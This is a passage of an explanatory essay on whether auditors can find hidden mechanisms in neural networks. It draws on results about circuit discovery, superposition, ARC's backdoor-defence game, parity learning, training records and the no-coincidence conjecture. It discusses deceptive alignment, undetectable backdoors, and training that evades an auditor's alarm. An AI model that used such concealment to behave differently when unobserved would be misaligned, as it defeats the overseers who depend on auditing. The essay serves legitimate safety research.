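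Language models have far more than six layers, so depth alone doesn't place them in the learnable cases. But the hard networks contain a planted random key, and the theorem does not show that a network trained on text resembles them. The theorem also concerns learning the whole function, while an auditor may need to know only whether a certain mechanism exists, which could be easier.

### Knowing the function without an explanation

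The weights determine the output on every input, so an auditor who has them knows the function. The proof by Chen and colleagues no longer applies, because the key is part of the weights. The remaining difficulty is finding a short explanation of the function, or an input with a particular property.

For a feature that never fires in the sample, the auditor can ask whether any input would make it fire, which is a form of neural network verification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states that verifiers can answer such questions exactly for ReLU networks, but often compute bounds that take less computation instead. The general problem is NP-hard because ReLU networks can evaluate any logical formula, and deciding whether some input makes a formula true is NP-hard. For example, when each input is 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) computes "x_1 and x_2",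 and larger networks can compute more complex formulas. The auditor also has to know which unit or direction to ask about.

Explanations of a network's behaviour usually take the form of circuits, the parts of the network that produce that behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study many versions of circuit search in multi-layer perceptrons, the basic type of network in which each layer feeds the next. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. One version of the search is to find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons for a single known input.

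Many variants of this problem are NP-hard. Trying all sets of 20 neurons out of 1,000 would take about 3 × 10^41 checks. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even for shallow networks, where depth is a small fixed parameter. Many variants are also hard to approximate, even if the circuit can be a fixed number of neurons too large or the algorithm can fail occasionally.

A global circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Some circuit problems are in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which is above NP if standard conjectures hold. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether some circuit gives the right output on every input. Even checking a proposed answer to such a problem can be hard.

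The results are more favourable if the auditor accepts a less concise circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain neurons that do nothing. If the auditor removes all the neurons in a fixed order, removing one of them must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a step by repeatedly testing the halfway point and continuing in the half where the change must occur. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten checks.

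Hadad and colleagues use a small example to show how much this weaker goal leaves undetermined. Their network takes two input bits, x_1 and x_2, and outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are v_1 = x_2, v_2 = v_3 = x_1, v_4 = v_5 = x_1 XOR x_2, and v_6 = 0. Everything except v_1 cancels, so the output is x_2.

| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides working | Example |
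|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v_1 to v_5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v_1, v_2, v_3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v_2, v_4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | v_1 |

The number of checks needed to find a locally minimal circuit grows at most with the square of the number of components, so 1,000 components could take up to about a million checks. The result can still be misleading because a smaller part of the circuit may work on its own. In the example, removing v_2 or v_3 alone breaks the locally minimal circuit, but removing both leaves v_1, which works. This could not happen if adding components never broke a working circuit, because every locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal.

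The last two circuits in the table share no components, although both explain the same output and neither has an unnecessary part. Knowing the function completely is therefore not enough to identify a single mechanism. The weights alone do not show which parts developed first, though the training record might.

A successful search for the smallest circuit that matches a network on known inputs will discard any mechanism that does nothing on those inputs, including a hidden one that an auditor is looking for. Adolfi and colleagues connect the difference between such local circuits and global ones to experiments in which a circuit appeared faithful but did not reflect the network's wider behaviour. Hadad and colleagues reduce the gap by using verifiers to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a region around each input. In their tests on image networks, tiny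 changes to the input could break circuits that an ordinary sampling method had found. Their guarantee does not cover inputs outside the chosen regions, and a hidden mechanism's trigger might be among those inputs.

Explaining a single decision in terms of its inputs is hard for similar reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees a classifier's decision however the other values change. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with n inputs, even finding a sufficient reason whose length is within a factor of nearly √n of the shortest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

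These are all worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about real interpretability problems to justify extra assumptions. They also treat each neuron as one unit, so under superposition even the smallest circuit may be hard to interpret without a dictionary.

### How many features a layer can compute

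The weights also limit how many features can be hidden in a network. With random directions, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can store around 6 × 10^26 features with every overlap below 1/4. But a direction matters only if some part of the network computes a feature along it, and Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes far more space than storing them.

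The proof counts the tasks a layer might have to perform. Suppose a layer receives M features and must output them in a given order. Each of the M! possible orders requires different weights, so an architecture that can produce every order needs at least M! possible weight settings, which takes about M log M bits. A layer of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, or 268 million bits at 16 bits per weight. By this count, it can handle arbitrary orders of at most about 12 million features.

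For a network of width m with fixed depth and precision, the limit is on the order of m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit prove the same kind of limit for networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, and extend it to networks that make errors on some inputs. Because the argument relies only on counting the possible settings of the weights, it holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections.

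They also construct networks that come close to the limit. In one construction, each output feature gets its own random set of neurons. Both of its input features add 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1. After a ReLU, these neurons remain active only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap, so other outputs cause some interference, which the network removes by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. Later work by Adler and colleagues found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

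The construction suits only very sparse inputs, because the resources it needs include a factor of 2^v for v active features. With the running case's 100 active features, that factor is about 10^30. The lower bound doesn't have this problem because it already holds with two active features, and the running case's million features are well within its range.

Shi and colleagues describe the result as one about networks that can compute every task in a specified family, so the bound does not strictly limit the number of features in a particular network. An architecture needs many bits to be capable of every task in the family, but a single regular task, such as moving every feature one place along, can take few bits to specify however many features there are. The bounds are also weaker when the order of the outputs does not matter.

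If no simple rule connects the features, an auditor could use the count to decide how large a dictionary to train. The count would not rule out a hidden mechanism, which might need only one of the 12 million features.

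## Whether ordinary training could hide a mechanism from auditors

Even if features are hard to recover, a mechanism can stay hidden in a trained network only if three more claims are true. First, an auditor cannot notice the mechanism at work without first finding its feature direction. Second, ordinary training can produce a mechanism that no efficient search can find, even though nobody is trying to hide one. Third, the record of training does not reveal the mechanism.

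### Whether an alarm needs the feature's direction

Researchers argued about detection in an online discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* by Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), which studies small networks trained on limited data. The networks stored each example along its own direction when there were few training examples, and stored the underlying features instead when there were many. In a follow-up experiment, Adam Jermyn repeated some of the training examples, and a network stored both individual examples and features.

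Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, treated the memorised example as a stand-in for a harmful special case in superposition with many benign features. An auditor would have to tell whether the harmful feature had fired or an unusual mix of ordinary features had produced a similar activation. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs on which a network reaches its output in an unusual way. Olah concluded that it "will require solving superposition" if superposition is widespread.

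Another commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed, arguing that training already finds weights that use superposed features, so a similar process might learn an explanation of the network without anyone listing its features. The commenter conceded that this argument doesn't quite work as stated. Olah replied that anyone who knows whether a feature has fired can easily learn the true sparse code, so a working detector would be enough to recover the features. The commenter answered that a detector only has to detect that something atypical has fired, without identifying the feature or its direction.

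How much an auditor can learn from a detector depends on what the detector outputs. Suppose the detector in the running case labels every activation by whether one particular feature fired. The auditor can then average the activations where the feature fired and subtract the average of the rest. If features are independent and have value 1 when active, the result is the feature's direction plus noise from the other active features. The direction has length 1 and the noise has length about 10/√M after M firings, so 430 firings give an estimate with a cosine of 0.9 to the true direction. Collecting them takes about 4.3 million inputs and very little computation, whereas the fourth-moment search without labels needed around 600 million inputs.

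These labels give no information about the other 999,999 directions, and they may not even isolate the one they are for. If "December" fires on 80% of the inputs that contain "Christmas" and rarely otherwise, the estimated "Christmas" direction will include about 0.8 of the "December" direction. Removing that component would require labels for "December" as well. Olah's argument therefore holds for a method that can label every feature separately, but a detector for one harmful feature is far from a full dictionary of features.

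An alarm for anything atypical gives the auditor less information. Suppose it covers 1,000 features, each of which fires once in a billion inputs, and doesn't indicate which one fired. The average of the flagged activations is then a blend of 1,000 directions, with a cosine of only about 0.03 to each. The auditor has to use dictionary learning again, but on much better data, because each feature fires on one flagged input in 1,000. By the earlier rough estimate, a fourth-moment search would need about 660,000 flagged inputs. To collect them, the auditor would have to run about 7 × 10^11 inputs through the alarm, a million times fewer than the search would need without it.

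The commenter was right that raising an alarm can be easier than recovering the dictionary. But an alarm triggered by any rare feature would go off too often. Olah expects that many features of language models, such as those for particular people or restaurants, fire on fewer than one token in ten million. A million features firing at that rate would set off the alarm on about one token in ten. A useful alarm has to pick out the atypical features that matter for the behaviour in question.

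The commenter suggested doing this by searching, for each new input, for an explanation of the network's behaviour on trusted inputs that does not also cover the new one, and flagging the input if the search succeeds. The commenter acknowledged that this is very inefficient without shortcuts, because each input needs its own search.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied alarms of this kind without assuming anything about features. ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a system to a model with a backdoor, a modification that changes the model's behaviour only on inputs with a secret trigger.

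Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the finished model can detect. An auditor who monitors the model in use has a different task, which is to decide whether the current input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which outputs 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
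2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which. The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw more inputs.

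The trigger has to be chosen at random after f, because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of f and f*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with an input on which that function almost certainly outputs 0.

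With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Otherwise, the attacker can use only the d inputs in such a set, start from a random pattern and flip its value at the trigger. This changes the function on a fraction 1/d of the inputs and gives another random pattern, so the defender can only guess.

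When ε is smaller, the defender can reconstruct what f would have output on the suspicious input. The defender trains a new model on a sample of the given function's outputs, keeping the sample small enough that it probably misses every input on which f and f* differ. The new model then approximates f, whichever function the defender received. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the trained models on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the result differs from the given function's actual output.

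Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If d is ten billion, the bound guarantees 95% confidence only when ε is below about 3 in 10 trillion.

ARC argues that a deceptive network would probably meet this kind of condition. Developers scale training sets roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so deceptive behaviour more common than 1/d would show up during training, which would then remove it. This assumes that training penalises the behaviour when it appears.

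But ARC doubts that the defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence resamples around a random trigger, while a deceptive system's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it was still in training. Training a new model could also reproduce whatever caused the deception, and other methods of finding a more "normal" version of the network might also favour deceptive strategies. ARC suspects that its result relies on this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment.

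The defence is also too slow, because the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. An efficient learning algorithm for the class of functions would give an efficient defence, but the earlier results on deep networks suggest that none exists in general. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can make the two functions differ only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

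An efficient defence can exist without learning, though, as it does for decision trees, which reach an output by checking one input bit at a time. A leaf at depth a handles 1/2^a of uniformly random inputs. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least 1/2^(a+b) of inputs. If they may disagree on at most ε = 1/2^40 of inputs, at least one of the depths must be 20 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs get that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches depth 20.

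Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function computes its output. They think such defences have the best chance of transferring to deceptive alignment, but have few examples of them. A natural extension of the defence to logical formulas would flag inputs that give some gate an unlikely combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. It has a single exceptional input, yet every gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. An auditor who checks a network's components one at a time could miss a mechanism in the same way.

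### What changes when nobody is attacking

The impossibility result assumes an attacker who picks a secret and hides it on purpose. Ordinary training only lowers the loss, and making a mechanism hard to find doesn't help with that. ARC considers it rather unlikely that the precise structure in its proof would arise from training, but it adds that trained networks are already largely obfuscated to the people who study them, so a looser structure might arise.

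Better tools may let researchers understand a network they do not yet understand, but the theorem describes a kind of obscurity that no efficient tool can overcome. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce this second kind. Training could favor it if the developer penalized the network for setting off an auditor's alarm, because weights that evade the alarm would then have a lower loss.

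The efficiency of training does not guarantee that an efficient auditor who sees only the finished network can undo what training did. Efficient processes can create problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. For example, a computer can multiply two large random primes almost instantly, but no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Like the choice of primes, training also involves plenty of randomness, in the initial weights and the order of the data.

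Gradient descent is restricted in a way that an attacker is not, because each update depends on how the training examples affect the loss. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on an example, that example's gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is zero. A neuron that stayed inactive on every example throughout training would keep its random starting weights, apart from any weight decay. Olah makes a looser version of this point in the same discussion, writing that he expects "alarming machinery must form somewhere on the training set".

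A mechanism could still go through training without ever firing as a whole. Training might build several parts for separate, useful purposes, and these might act together only on a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. The training activations would then contain the parts but not the feature that responds to this combination. An attacker who writes the weights by hand could build the same kind of mechanism from parts that have no other use.

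### What gradient descent can find

Auditors would have a stronger reassurance if gradient descent found only structure that leaves a statistical trace, because they could then follow the same trace. Parity learning is a good test of this claim. Each input is a list of random bits, written as +1 or −1, the target is the product of k of them, and the learner has to find which k. The product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the target, so a learner that has found only some of the right bits gets no sign of progress.

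Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained several kinds of network on this problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The networks did learn parities of a few bits. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Their analysis showed that training had been making steady progress that the loss didn't reflect, rather than searching at random until it happened on a solution.

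A network with five input bits shows where this progress comes from. Let the target be x_1 x_2, and let a ReLU neuron start with all five weights equal to 1, so that it is active whenever most of the bits are +1. The first training update to weight i is proportional to the average of x_1 x_2 x_i over all inputs, with inputs that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero. This average is 3/16 for the first two weights and −1/16 for the other three. No single bit is correlated with the target, but the neuron's nonlinearity makes the two relevant weights change differently from the other three, and training amplifies the difference.

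The difference shrinks quickly as k grows. The table gives the calculation for one such neuron with 4,097 input bits (an odd number avoids ties). The last column is the number of examples at which the signal on a relevant weight equals the sampling noise. It describes only the first step but gives an idea of the scale.

| Bits in the parity, k | Possible sets of k bits | Examples needed, roughly |
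|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 million | 13,000 |
| 4 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 6 | 7 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^28 |

Barak, Edelman and colleagues found the same general pattern in whole training runs. The number of steps grew as a power of the number of input bits, with an exponent proportional to k, and this growth was close to the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. Even 10^13 training examples, a plausible token count for a language model, would be enough for only the first two rows.

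An auditor could follow this trace using either the training data with its targets or the weights, which end up with unusual values for the relevant inputs. The inputs are random, so they don't reveal the chosen bits without the targets. Loss curves would be misleading, since they stay flat while the mechanism forms.

The reassurance is also false as a general theorem. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon proved that for any efficient method of learning from examples, some polynomial-size network with a suitable starting point learns the same functions when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time.

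A parity that leaves no usable statistical trace can still be learned if the examples contain no errors. Each example then gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the set, and slightly more than 4,097 equations are enough to determine the set by elimination, whatever the value of k. That takes roughly 7 × 10^10 steps, while the row for k = 10 lists about 10^29 examples. Abbe and Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn in this way too. They also proved that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise cannot learn general parities, whatever its starting point, because averaging over many examples destroys the exact information that elimination relies on.

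In Abbe and Sandon's construction, the initial weights already encode the learning algorithm, and gradient updates run it. Random initial weights would almost never encode such an algorithm. The theorem therefore shows that using gradient descent doesn't by itself guarantee a statistical trace. A convincing guarantee would also have to cover initial weights, batch sizes and noise, and no known theorem does this for language models. A large network might also develop something similar partway through training.

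Even a complete theory of what gradient descent can learn would not fully settle whether ordinary training could hide a mechanism, because these results are about behaviour on inputs like the training data. A hidden mechanism matters most on inputs unlike the training data, where the data don't determine the right output and the network's behaviour is a side effect of how it learned to handle the inputs it was trained on.

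### What the record of training adds

The primes in the earlier example are hard to recover from their product, but anyone who watched the multiplication knows them. ARC makes the same point about its impossibility result, in which a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. Ordinary training has no single key, but the training record contains every random choice that went into the network, along with the data and the intermediate weights.

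Some uses of the training record take little computation. Suppose a developer trains a network with ten billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and saves 10,000 copies along the way. At two bytes per parameter, the copies take up 200 terabytes. If an auditor finds a suspicious behaviour in the final network that the first copy lacks, a binary search of about 14 checks can find two consecutive copies between which it appeared, a span of 20 million tokens. Replaying those tokens with their gradients takes around 20 minutes on a machine doing 10^15 operations a second, and the auditor can then see which examples pushed the weights towards the new behaviour.

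The saved copies matter because retraining from the same random seed may not produce the same network. Bal's autoencoders recovered very different numbers of features when the order of calculations changed. Replaying a whole run would also take about 140 days on the same machine, while replaying one interval would take 20 minutes.

An auditor can use the binary search only to look for a behaviour they already suspect. Without a suspicion, they would face 9,999 sets of changes, each affecting most of the ten billion weights. The features behind those changes are in superposition, so although the record provides extra information, the auditor would still need an algorithm that can use it to recover the features. ARC proposes studying a version of its game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations, but it has not announced a theorem for it.

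### Training a network and its explanation together

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more ambitious use of the record, which is to estimate how often a network would produce a catastrophic output. Running the network on random inputs is too slow if catastrophes are rare. But suppose an analysis shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is then 10^−18. Estimating it directly would take around 10^18 runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

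ARC conjectures that a general version of this is possible and calls it the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights. In the time it takes to run the network R times, the estimator should be at least as accurate as the average of R random runs. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of the term.

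An explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, the network also receives a random context as part of its input, and the estimator must do well on average over contexts that could not be predicted when the explanation was written.

A good explanation is of little use if it takes too long to find, so ARC adds a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm, ARC postulates an explaining algorithm that receives the same random seed, takes at most a constant factor longer and produces a good enough explanation. ARC imagines the explaining algorithm observing training and building the explanation as the network develops. If both algorithms took equally long, the total time would be double that of training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

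If this principle holds, training cannot easily hide a mechanism from the explaining algorithm, which would have access to the mechanism when training created it and would not have to recover it later. ARC expects that the explanation could be as incomprehensible to humans as the network. Another algorithm, rather than a person reading a list of features, would use the explanation to compute the estimate.

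Matching random sampling is a weak requirement when catastrophes are very rare. For a probability of 10^−18 and a million runs, the permitted error is about 10^−12, a million times larger than the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would meet the requirement. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. The principle doesn't guarantee this, and it guarantees accuracy only on average over random seeds, so the estimate could be inaccurate for an unusually bad training run.

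Outside auditors may also be unable to check an explanation of a network. If the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be extreme, the explaining algorithm can detect this but may have no short way to prove it. The estimator then has to accept the explanation without checking it. ARC is comfortable with this because the guarantee covers explanations from the prescribed algorithm. A regulator who receives both the network and the explanation from a company would also need evidence that the company ran that algorithm on the real training process. ARC considers a version in which the estimator could check the explanation, but this multiplies its running time by the size of the weights, a factor of at least ten billion for a network with ten billion parameters.

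ARC's progress so far is on networks much simpler than language models. In 2025 it reported a method that does as well as sampling at estimating the overlap of randomly chosen half-spaces, or equivalently, how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. It also believed it had a method for deeper random networks, which experiments supported, and was still working on a proof. Its solution for trained networks was partial and covered only two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained. The explanation in that case consists of tables of coefficients, which the explaining algorithm can probably learn alongside gradient descent.

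### Whether every surprising mechanism has an explanation

This programme rests on the belief that surprising structure always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. A trained network's low loss would be very surprising in a random network, so on this view the trained network's structure must contain an explanation.

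ARC's formal version is about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be around 10^−445. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

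ARC conjectures that one efficient verifier can recognise all such reasons. For every circuit with the property, the verifier would accept some explanation of polynomial length, while for 99% of random circuits it would accept none. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever an NP problem has no solution, there is a short, easily checked proof of this. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. ARC's version is much weaker because the verifier may make mistakes on a small share of circuits.

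*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans towards the view that the conjecture is false. Its argument checks each circuit twice to reduce the verifier's mistakes. It translates each circuit into another, so that circuits with the property keep it and wrongly accepted circuits turn into circuits without it. A circuit passes only if the verifier accepts both the original and the translation. If each round removes at least some fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes, repeating the process can make the share of wrongly accepted circuits arbitrarily small.

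The conjecture would then imply much stronger versions of itself, which makes it look less plausible. But the argument must also assume that the verifier does not systematically accept the translated mistakes. One respondent saw no clear reason to believe this assumption, and found the stronger conjecture plausible anyway because the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks.

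The conjecture may not be settled for a long time. Disproving it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance. ARC has said that if it learned the conjecture was false, it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction.

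Even if the conjecture is true, it would not let an auditor rule out a single trigger with certainty. ARC describes circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and have no visible structure in the rest. On average, such a circuit has about one exceptional combination of the remaining bits, so roughly 37% have none and 63% have at least one. The verifier must accept the circuits with no exceptions because they have the property. Since no visible structure distinguishes them from the circuits with exceptions, it must accept those too.
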